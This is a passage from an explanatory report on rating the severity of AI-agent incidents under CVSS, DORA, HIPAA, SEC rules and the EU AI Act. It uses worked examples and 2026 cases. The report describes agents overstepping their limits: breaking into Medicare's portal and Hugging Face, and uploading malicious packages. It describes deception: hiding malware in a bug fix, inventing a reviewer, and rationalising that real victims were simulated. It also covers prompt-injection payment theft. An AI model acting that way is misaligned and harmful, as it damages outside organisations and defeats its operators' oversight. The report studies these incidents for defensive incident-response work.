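The raters agreed that the attack needed no user interaction, though the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Counting that question as interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. The argument for rating user interaction as "none" is that employees ask Copilot questions all day without prompting from the attacker. An earlier version of the attack needed the employee to click a link, so Microsoft's AI bug bar would have rated it "important" instead of "critical".

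Sources disagree on how severe EchoLeak is. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3, or critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a company that sells security scanning, rates it 7.5, or high. A company that escalates only critical flaws would have escalated EchoLeak if it relied on INCIBE's rating, but not if it relied on Intruder's.

Microsoft's entry also records that no exploit code was known and that an official fix existed. FIRST's weights for those facts lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is high. A company with a high confidentiality requirement would instead raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 9.3 and Microsoft's from 9.3 to 10.0, before any allowance for the fix.

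CISA also changed its SSVC answer for technical impact, from "partial" in its first entry on 11 June to "total" three days later, as the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows.

### A four-level grade for exposed data

A grading system can also underrate a leak because someone wrote the evidence in the wrong place. dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes such a case in NeuroSploit, a program whose AI agents attack websites to find their flaws. He proposes that a separate model grade any exposed data on four levels:

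- None: the flaw exposed no data.
- Common: application data that isn't sensitive.
- Sensitive: personal or business-critical data.
- Secrets: credentials, API keys and payment data.

The test site had a flaw that let any registered customer read every user's full record, including the administrator's password in plain text and a working API key. In the first run, a language model rated the flaw 9.1 (critical) after detecting the words "plaintext password" in the agent's written account.

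The second run used a CVSS calculator that accepted evidence only from a designated field. The agent had described the password in its account but left that field empty, so the calculator had no evidence of a confidentiality loss and the score fell to 3.1 (low). Dos Santos then changed the program to copy the evidence into the field and added the four-level grade. The grading model put the probability of "secrets" at 0.94, and the flaw scored 9.1 again.

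One of the agents showed how important the password was by using it to log in and open the administrator's panel. This access also helps explain the severity score of 9.1, which is too high for a flaw that damages only confidentiality. An attacker with an administrator's password could plausibly damage integrity or availability too.

The program also corrected some inflated ratings, lowering flaws from critical to high because the attack had reached the database's command interpreter but extracted nothing. The lower ratings were based on what the attacker actually read rather than everything they could have read.

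This is weak evidence that the grade works in general, because Dos Santos ran each version once, on one site, and changed other parts of the program between runs. He presents the results as observations, not as a controlled experiment. However, the 3.1 does show a definite fault in the program, which treated a blank field as proof that no data had leaked.

NVD's analysts, by contrast, assume the worst and score a vulnerability 10.0 if the vendor announces it without any details, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. That is safer than scoring a leaked password 3.1, but it would make every poorly documented flaw critical. A company grading its agents' leaks could instead add an "unknown" value and require someone to read the full account before giving a low rating.

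The four levels also rank data more by what a thief could do with it next than by how long the harm lasts. A card number counts as a secret and a diagnosis only as "sensitive", even though a patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way a bank can replace a card number. The levels don't account for the number of people affected either, so one customer's address and a million customers' addresses get the same grade.

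## Finance and healthcare: how the field of use changes the rating

Domain stakes are the harm that a failure can cause in the field where an agent works. An agent that can edit one database field might change a lunch order in a canteen or a drug dose in a hospital. The privilege is the same and neither record has to be secret, but changing the dose could kill someone. An organisation can account for domain stakes by giving impact more weight, by lowering the threshold for the top severity band, or by treating them as a separate legal duty that leaves the technical score unchanged.

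### Weight, threshold or duty

Suppose an attacker can make an agent alter records over the network, without an account or a user's help, but can do no other damage. The CVSS 3.1 base score is 7.5 (High), whatever the records contain.

The analyst can adjust that score with a CVSS weight called the integrity requirement, which works like the confidentiality requirement for sensitive data. In a hospital's dosing system, a false record could be catastrophic, so the analyst sets the requirement to high and the score rises to 9.3 (critical). In the canteen, the requirement is low and the score falls to 5.7 (medium).

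A lower threshold leaves the score at 7.5 but changes its label. The hospital might start the critical band at 7.0 instead of 9.0 for any system involved in treatment. Staff can follow this rule without recalculating anything. But it applies to every flaw in those systems, so a flaw that discloses a list of drug suppliers could become critical too.

If the field of use affects only legal duties, the flaw stays at 7.5. If someone exploits it, the hospital decides separately whom it has to notify. The hospital's scores remain comparable with other organisations' scores, but someone who reads only the score won't learn that patients were in danger.

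A team that raises a flaw's score and also lowers the threshold for a high rating can count the same stakes twice. Suppose a flaw at a hospital lets an attacker alter only minor details, so its base score is 5.3. A high integrity requirement raises the score to 6.1, which is still medium. If the hospital instead keeps the base score and starts the high band at 6.0, the flaw also stays medium. With both changes, the flaw becomes high, although the hospital has learned nothing new about it.

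### What makes a financial incident "major" in the EU

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies to report major incidents in their computer systems to their supervisors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test for "major", which gives a yes or no instead of a severity band.

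An incident can be major only if it affected critical services. That means it did at least one of the following:

- affected systems that support a critical or important function of the firm
- affected a financial service that needs authorisation or is under supervision
- gave someone successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems.

The firm then compares the incident with six sets of thresholds.

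| Criterion | What is enough to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved in it; more than 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart that matters especially to the firm's business or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
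| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime of a service that supports a critical function |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data losses | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; or any other successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses |
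| Economic impact | Actual or likely costs and losses above €100,000 |

An incident that affected critical services is major if it reaches at least two of the six thresholds. If it involved malicious access that may result in data losses, it doesn't need to reach a second threshold. The European Commission explains that an intrusion may have serious consequences even when nobody yet knows its effects, and may spread to other financial firms.

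The firm counts the thresholds an incident reaches instead of adding up scores, so it doesn't do arithmetic on ranks. The drawback is that the count doesn't reflect how far an incident exceeds a threshold. A loss of €50 million and a loss of €100,001 each add one to the count for reaching the economic threshold.

Under DORA, the economic figure includes stolen money for which the firm is liable, extra staff costs, legal advice, compensation and lost revenue. It excludes the cost of improvements made after the incident, and the firm can't subtract money it recovers. In the earlier example of one incident with three grades, the company lowered its grade after banks returned $590,000 of the $620,000 that its agent had sent to thieves. A financial firm liable for the same loss would have to count the full $620,000.

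#### A payment agent under DORA

In this invented example, a licensed payment firm uses an agent to pay 40,000 shops their card takings. The agent normally makes 20,000 payouts a day, worth €8 million in total. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document makes the agent redirect 300 payouts, worth €90,000, due to 250 shops. After six hours an employee notices and suspends the service, and 90 minutes later it is running correctly again. The firm is liable for the stolen money and spends another €25,000 on overtime and lawyers.

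| Criterion | Facts | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | 0.6% of clients, 1.5% of daily transactions, 1.1% of daily value | No |
| Reputation | No press coverage or complaints so far | No |
| Duration and downtime | 7.5 hours in all, 1.5 hours of downtime | No |
| Geographical spread | All the shops are in one country | No |
| Data losses | The agent replaced correct account numbers with false ones | Arguable |
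| Economic impact | €115,000 | Yes |

Payments need authorisation, so the incident affected critical services. Whether it was major depends on the data losses. The thief never logged in, and the agent used valid credentials throughout. If the firm decides that the hidden instruction still gave the thief unauthorised access, the incident is major on that ground alone. If not, the false account numbers might count as damage to integrity that harms the business. Together with the economic loss, that would meet two thresholds, which is enough to make the incident major. If the firm rejects both arguments, the incident meets only one threshold and the firm does not have to report it.

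The argument for calling it access seems stronger when we consider the rule's purpose. The thief gained use of a payment system without permission, and the data-loss criterion exists partly to catch intrusions whose effects are unclear. But the drafters were plainly thinking of someone getting into a network, not someone persuading software already inside it.

The word "other" in the data-losses row also causes difficulty. The regulation's preamble treats malicious access to systems that support critical functions as always major, so a firm would be unwise to rely on a literal reading of the word. Read literally, an intrusion that has already damaged data and harmed the business falls under the first condition and needs a second threshold to be major, while one that only might have damaged data is major without it.

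Suppose instead that there was no attacker, and the agent misread the document and paid the wrong accounts. The malicious access rule no longer applies. If the firm also decides that the false numbers didn't reach the data-loss threshold, the incident isn't major until it reaches another threshold, most likely duration. Plausible-looking payments could easily go unnoticed for more than a day. Duration and a €100,000 loss would then make the incident major even at a large bank, where €100,000 is a trivial sum.

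Poor logs can make the measured duration of an incident too short. A firm that can't tell when an incident began measures it from the moment of detection, unless it finds an earlier start in its logs or other data. If there is no record of the agent's first false payment, a three-week problem could count as one afternoon. When client or transaction numbers are missing, however, the firm must estimate them from comparable periods.

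DORA also counts repeated small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and would together pass the test. Three thefts of €40,000 each through the same agent would therefore together exceed the economic threshold. Firms have to check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

A firm may also report a significant cyber threat before anything has happened. The threat must be highly likely to materialise, and it must be able to affect critical functions or other firms and to reach certain thresholds. Likelihood is therefore part of the classification.

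### What matters to investors in the US

American listed companies face a different test, which is whether an incident is material to their shareholders. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires them to decide this without unreasonable delay after discovering a cybersecurity incident, and to disclose a material incident within four business days of that decision. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

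Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, and there is no fixed dollar threshold. A theft of $620,000 is about 0.16% of profit for a manufacturer that earns $400 million a year, and about 41% for one that earns $1.5 million. The larger company may still have to disclose the theft if it reveals that an agent could approve payments without any check, since investors may care more about that weakness than about the money.

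The materiality test doesn't depend on the company's industry, and it can give a low result for severe harm. If a listed hospital group's agent revealed the psychiatric notes of 200 patients, the leak could devastate those patients without affecting the share price. A security team that defined "critical" as "material" would be rating the harm to investors instead of the harm to patients.

The SEC's definition of an incident covers unauthorised occurrences, including accidental ones and series of related ones, so an agent's mistake could qualify without an attacker. It may be harder to decide whether an action was "unauthorised" when the company had given the agent permission to take it, as with the invoice agent whose owner had left.

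### Three kinds of harm in a hospital, one score

In healthcare, the same technical failure can be a nuisance or a threat to life. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried to score attacks on a model of a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers patients and clinicians, reads health records, and calls outside services such as translators. An orchestrator, the agent part of the system, plans tasks and passes them to the language model and other tools.

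The study assigns a CVSS 3.1 impact to each of three goals an attacker might have.

| Attacker's goal | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures, for example by changing treatment advice | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Leak health records | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Block access to records | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

Each of the three goals (a false treatment recommendation, a stolen record or an outage) has one high impact and no others, so all three get the same impact subscore, 3.60.

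The rest of the score comes from how easily an attacker can reach the goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a tree of the necessary steps and gave each step the exploitability of a comparable published vulnerability. They used the value of the easiest route when an attacker can choose between routes, and the value of the hardest step when an attacker must complete several.

To inject a prompt, an attacker must first control some of the text that reaches the model. The five ways of doing this have exploitability values from 2.07 (a stolen key) to 3.89 (a user's hijacked computer), and this stage gets the highest, 3.89. Injecting the instruction also gets 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding the impact of 3.60 gives a base score of 7.5.

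Many other paths scored near 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of attacks that are easy to carry out over a network, and to the single high impact for each goal. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks. They use the scores mainly to compare defences, for which the change in exploitability matters more than the final score.

Stronger defences can lower the rating even though a patient who received a dangerous dose would be just as ill. When the researchers modelled stronger protection for all five routes to the prompt, exploitability fell to 1.62. The CVSS formula would then give a score of 5.3, or medium.

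The study's values are based on analogies with published flaws, not on real attacks or patient injuries, and some of those flaws have little to do with language models. Still, the equal impact values follow directly from the CVSS method, so any analysis that gave each goal one high impact would produce them.

A companion study by the same researchers replaces the CVSS impact with a scale that refers to patients. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, define five levels:

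| Level | Impact |
|---|---|
| 1, negligible | No clinical harm; affects only the interface or workflow |
| 2, minor | Affects a few non-critical patients; easy to recover from |
| 3, moderate | Recoverable clinical harm to one patient |
| 4, major | Serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many |
| 5, catastrophic | Life-threatening harm or system-wide failures |

This scale distinguishes a wrong dose from a broken menu, which the CVSS values can't do by themselves. It doesn't suit data leaks well, because most of its levels describe clinical harm. Under a literal reading, the theft of every patient's file could be level 1 if treatment continued as normal.

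Nagaraja and Bahsi then multiply impact by a likelihood from 1 to 5. A catastrophic attack with a likelihood of 2 scores 10, the same as a minor one that is almost certain. A hospital that adopts the scale should record the impact level alongside the score, or the two cases will look alike.

### Danger to people in CVSS 4.0

One of the two ways CVSS version 4.0 can record physical danger is a supplemental metric called Safety, which a vendor can publish with a score. Its defined values are "negligible", for minor injuries at worst, and "present", for anything more serious. Supplemental metrics never change the score, so a hospital can learn from Safety that a flaw could hurt someone, but has to decide for itself what to do about the flaw.

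The other is an environmental metric value called "safety". The hospital can use it in place of "high" when damage to the integrity or availability of a subsequent system could foreseeably cause serious injury or worse. This value does affect the score, because it moves the flaw to a more severe level in one of the metric groups behind the lookup table.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes a hospital's agent change doses in the prescribing system. The agent is the vulnerable system, and the prescribing system is a subsequent one. If nurses give the doses shown on screen without another check, the hospital can reasonably choose "safety" as the integrity value. If a pharmacist independently checks every dose, the choice is less clear, and the analyst has to judge whether a false dose could still foreseeably get past the pharmacist. That judgment is better based on how checks are done during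 a busy night shift than on the written procedure.

Confidentiality has no "safety" value, even though a leaked address can get someone killed. The rater would have to record that danger in the supplemental metric or a written note.

#### The rubric for medical devices

Before CVSS 4.0, MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wrote a rubric for applying CVSS 3.0 to medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, recognised the rubric as a qualified development tool in 2020. For each metric, the analyst answers structured questions about clinical use, such as whether a flaw could affect the delivery of therapy, diagnosis and monitoring, or clinicians' workflow. The answers lead to an ordinary CVSS value.

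MITRE's questions help because a security analyst may not know what a medical device does for a patient. A two-minute interruption is a small loss of availability on a reception computer but could be a serious one on a monitor that warns of cardiac arrest. An analyst could also ask them about an agent that writes to a dosing system, although MITRE wrote them for devices and didn't consider hidden instructions.

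The CVSS version 3 formula keeps a flaw that damages only one property (confidentiality, integrity or availability) below critical, even when the damaged record controls an infusion pump. Better answers to the scoring questions can't raise that cap, so to rate such a flaw as critical, the hospital would need to use the environmental metrics or its own safety assessment.

### When a health data leak must be reported in the US

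The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how American healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors handle patients' information. Its breach notification rule covers "unsecured" information, which broadly means data without adequate encryption. If someone obtains, uses or discloses such data in a way the law doesn't permit, the organisation must presume a breach. It can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the information was compromised. That assessment must consider at least four factors:

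- what the information was, and how easily it could identify someone
- who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

These resemble the questions about what an agent read, what data left and who received it, but the burden of proof is different. A security team without logs might record the exposure as unknown, while a hospital in the same position will usually have to treat the event as a breach because it has little evidence to rebut the presumption of one.

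The organisation must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach, however few they are. It must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more, but for smaller breaches it can wait until 60 days after the end of the year. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction, the organisation must also tell the media.

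Suppose a hijacked hospital agent opened 620 patients' files and emailed 480 of them to a stranger. If complete logs prove that the other 140 never reached anyone, the hospital may be able to limit the breach to 480 people. If the logs are incomplete, it may have to count all 620, in which case the later reporting deadline for smaller breaches no longer applies.

HIPAA's 500-person threshold is a reporting rule and works badly as a severity band. Used that way, it could rank a leak of 500 identifiable patients' appointment times above a leak of 499 HIV diagnoses. HIPAA also doesn't cover every company that holds health data. A fitness app with no connection to a healthcare provider or insurer may fall outside it, although a leaked diagnosis harms the user just as much.

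### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the outcomes in this table. The provider (the organisation that markets the system and either developed it or had it developed) must report the incident to a national authority by the deadline shown.

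| Outcome | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Providers have to report sooner if they establish a link between the system and the harm sooner, and they may send an incomplete report first. They get more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines don't rank incidents by severity. The deadlines probably reflect how fast the authorities would need to act to protect others.

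A near miss doesn't meet the act's definition of a serious incident. If an agent doubles a dose and a nurse catches the error in time, the provider has a serious fault to fix but doesn't have to report it as a serious incident. The payment agent's theft is harder to classify, because the act doesn't set how much lost money counts as serious harm to property.

These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or decide which emergency patients to treat first, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. An agent that pays a bank's suppliers wouldn't normally qualify, even though it works in finance. For medical devices and some systems already subject to equivalent reporting laws, the act limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights, which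 reduces duplicate reports.

The high-risk rules don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

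### Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent was supposed to use public statistics, but it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site refused the agent some information and the agent chose to "scale the fence".

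Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages released in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent used this access to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access.

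Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that researchers typically use the portal for aggregated data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the data "non-sensitive" but said the access was "obviously unacceptable", and Marles described the impact as "relatively minor". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government nevertheless set up a taskforce, whose work includes considering whether anyone committed a crime.

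The files involved are a better guide to the harm that occurred than the field is. In the public health insurer's case, the field alone would suggest a high grade, but the files contained statistics, settings and file names, which would suggest a low or medium one. Among earlier Australian breaches, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists the attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, which exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. A scheme that gave both cases the same grade because both involve health would be of little use.

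The vulnerability deserves a higher rating than the incident. A flaw that lets a stranger give a server instructions could score up to 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, depending on what those instructions can do. The test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. A malicious attacker might have falsified the published statistics or looked for a way into other systems. Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, and Marles said the Medicare system itself was unaffected.

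The field matters more before the evidence is in. When OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September, the agency had only OpenAI's account of what the company's agent had done 12 weeks earlier. The agency didn't notice the email until the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. During that time, the server's connection with Medicare was a good reason for a high provisional grade, because a grade that was too low could have left patients' records exposed. Once logs showed which files the agent had opened and which systems it could reach from the server, the agency's name should have stopped affecting the grade.

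Later disclosures also show why the team should keep such a grade open to revision. Marles initially said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites, including one belonging to Victoria's health department, appeared entirely normal. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later said agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said no individual medical records were involved there either.

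### A hospital agent that gives opening hours

Critics of domain weights can point to an agent on a hospital's website that only answers questions about opening hours. It reads one public page, has no access to patients' records and can't change anything. If every healthcare agent gets extra weight, the hospital agent will outrank one that can empty a shop's bank account. A sector label records who owns the agent, which is often a poor guide to the harm a failure would cause.

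The scores partly support the objection. Suppose a stranger can make the agent give false hours, which the analyst treats as a low integrity impact. Setting a high integrity requirement because the agent belongs to a hospital would again raise the CVSS 3.1 score only from 5.3 to 6.1. But if the hospital has also decided to rate any incident in a clinical organisation at least high, this incident will get that rating regardless of what else the analyst knows.

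When an agent gives patients the wrong opening hours, the severity depends on what they use the answer to decide and whether they have another source, such as an emergency telephone line. Saying that the physiotherapy clinic closes at four instead of five wastes patients' time, but telling someone with chest pain that the emergency department is closed could delay treatment and kill them. The agent has the same permissions in both cases and discloses no data, so a rating based only on permissions and data would be the same for both.

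The hospital should also check whether the opening-hours agent handles more than opening hours. Patients may type their symptoms when asking which department to visit, and if the hospital stores those conversations with names or contact details, the agent holds health data. The agent may also run under a service account that can open the appointment system, in which case an attacker could reach much more than its public page.

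Sector labels also miss some dangerous agents. A delivery company's agent might schedule oxygen for patients who depend on it at home. The company is in the transport sector, and the agent may hold only addresses and delivery times, but a week of altered deliveries could kill someone. Help Net Security recommends closer scrutiny of agents that handle healthcare or financial data. That would cover some agents outside those sectors, but it might not cover this one, because a delivery schedule doesn't look like healthcare data.

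A company can still use the sector to decide which agents to examine first and which laws to check. To rate severity, it could ask what someone will do because of the agent's action, what happens if that action is wrong, and how soon anyone could stop it. For the oxygen agent, the answer to the last question might be the number of hours left in a patient's cylinder.

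## Incidents without an attacker, and incidents without harm

The delivery company's agent might skip an oxygen delivery because a criminal planted a false instruction or because the model misread a timetable. The patient's cylinder runs out at the same hour either way. Yet many rating schemes include factors that describe an attacker. CVSS scores depend on what access the attacker needs and what the attacker gains, OWASP's risk rating method includes motive, and CISA's scoring system has a category for the type of attacker.

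A rater could treat the agent as the attacker. Suppose an invoice agent is asked only to list duplicate vendor records but deletes 300 that it thinks are duplicates. The CVSS 3.1 score is 0, because FIRST's rules count only what an attacker gains, and the agent could already delete records. If the rater ignores that rule and enters a high integrity impact, the agent's permissions count as privileges the attacker needed. The score is then 6.5 for an agent with an ordinary account and 4.9 for one with an administrator's account, so the more powerful agent gets the lower score. OWASP's method has a similar problem, because entering 0 for motive lowers the likelihood of something that has already happened.

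These schemes focus on whether someone gained unauthorized access, but an agent can do damage with access that its operator gave it. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. If its account can do both, only the agent's task rules out ordering, and access controls won't record a violation if it places an order.

### Control incidents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices that include a name for such events. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because an executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. "Super intelligence" therefore doesn't mean that the agents are smarter than people.

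The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) requires one or more agents to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

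The agencies contrast a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone directing it to. A control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an AI system moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

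Applied to cases from earlier sections, the definition gives these results:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database during a freeze | Yes | Nobody directed the deletion, and it broke a limit on the task |
| A hidden instruction makes the invoice agent redirect payments | No | An attacker directed the action |
| The invoice agent keeps reading contracts after its owner leaves | No | The agent is still doing what the company told it to do |
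| The oxygen agent misreads a timetable and skips a delivery | Probably not | The agent made a mistake within its task and broke no control |

The skipped delivery could kill someone, while Lemkin got his database back. The category describes only how an incident came about, so a rater has to assess its severity separately.

Press accounts go slightly further than the document in excluding prompt injection. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar says the definition excludes actions caused by it. In a footnote, the agencies call such actions instructed and "therefore not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room for mixed cases. Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction to email a file to a stranger. The mail system blocks the message, so the agent creates an account on a file-sharing site to get round the block. The attacker directed the theft but arguably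 not the creation of the account, so that step might still count as a control incident.

The agencies don't set severity criteria. They name two factors that may affect severity, the actions the agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but tell operators to establish their own scoring and list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but two laboratories could follow all of it and grade the same event differently. They could also disagree about whether to record the event, since the agencies don't define "significant".

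A control incident can be minor. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) reserves "loss of control" for cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are potentially catastrophic. An agent that orders office chairs without permission has exceeded its task, but the incident doesn't meet that definition or call for an emergency response.

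### The organisations on the receiving end

According to the critic in TechRadar, four laboratories disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half of those incidents reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80. None of the outside parties he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

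He also objects that the monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits the credentials an agent uses to act in other people's systems, such as OAuth grants and tokens. Under the practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest.

The document does address victims. According to National Law Review, it says laboratories should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. A victim can also use ordinary incident guidance, because for the victim the event is an intrusion. It still has to grade its own losses, since the laboratory's grade may reflect only how quickly the laboratory's staff ended the escape.

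### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* notes that Hugging Face later briefed 650 security chiefs on its response.

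Anthropic found the second case when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let them connect. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. One of those systems belonged to a security vendor.

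The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran one evaluation 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected software developers for targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. The agent hid malware in what looked like a routine bug fix and invented an independent reviewer to vouch for the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

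Anthropic's review found about one incident per 47,000 runs, while about 8% of the institute's runs contained unsanctioned actions. Neither rate measures severity, and the two aren't comparable because the institute had deliberately loosened its controls.

#### What the agents believed

These cases could be separated by intent, which differed sharply among the three Claude models in Anthropic's review. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real production systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

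If a mistaken belief lowered the grade, Mythos 5's attack would rate below Opus 4.7's even if both victims suffered the same loss. It is also hard to establish that a model held such a belief. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the institute's evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

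They advise treating the behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The agent's reasoning is best recorded in a note separate from the severity rating. It may help predict whether the agent will do the same thing again, which affects how urgently the fault needs fixing.

### Known harm or possible harm

The UK institute found no real-world harm from the malicious bug fix, so the fix was a near miss under the definition used here. Under the definition used by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, it was a control incident, because the agent had already broken the limits on its task. They use "near-miss" for an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The OECD calls an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was plausible.

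Some scales grade only the harm that occurred. The tracker described in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate reported AI incidents on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. This is reasonable for measuring damage across many incidents, but a security team that graded the same way would give low ratings to dangerous actions that happened to cause no harm. If the maintainer had been tired and accepted the code, the same actions could have been rated catastrophic instead of negligible.

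Grading by the worst imaginable outcome has the opposite fault. An agent that can write malware and reach the internet could, in principle, shut down a hospital. All 19 actions would then be rated critical, and the ratings wouldn't distinguish the malicious bug fix from an agent signing up for an account it didn't need.

Other fields have dealt with near misses for longer. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), from CNA, a research organisation that works with the US military, recommends collecting near-miss data according to how severe the outcome could have been. It also advises leaders to treat near misses as chances to solve a problem early, because people need to trust a reporting system before they use it. Automatically rating near misses "critical" would undermine that trust if staff expected blame to follow.

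What prevented the harm also matters. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, sort cybersecurity near misses by whether a person or a system stopped the attack, and whether the intervention was active or passive. The maintainer who refused the code is a clear example of a person intervening. But when GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server on the open internet, no person or safeguard stopped the attack. It failed only because the server used a port that no real-world machine would query.

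### Grading by boundary and access

A middle rule grades an incident by the boundary the agent crossed and the harm that its real access allowed. It can be applied in four steps:

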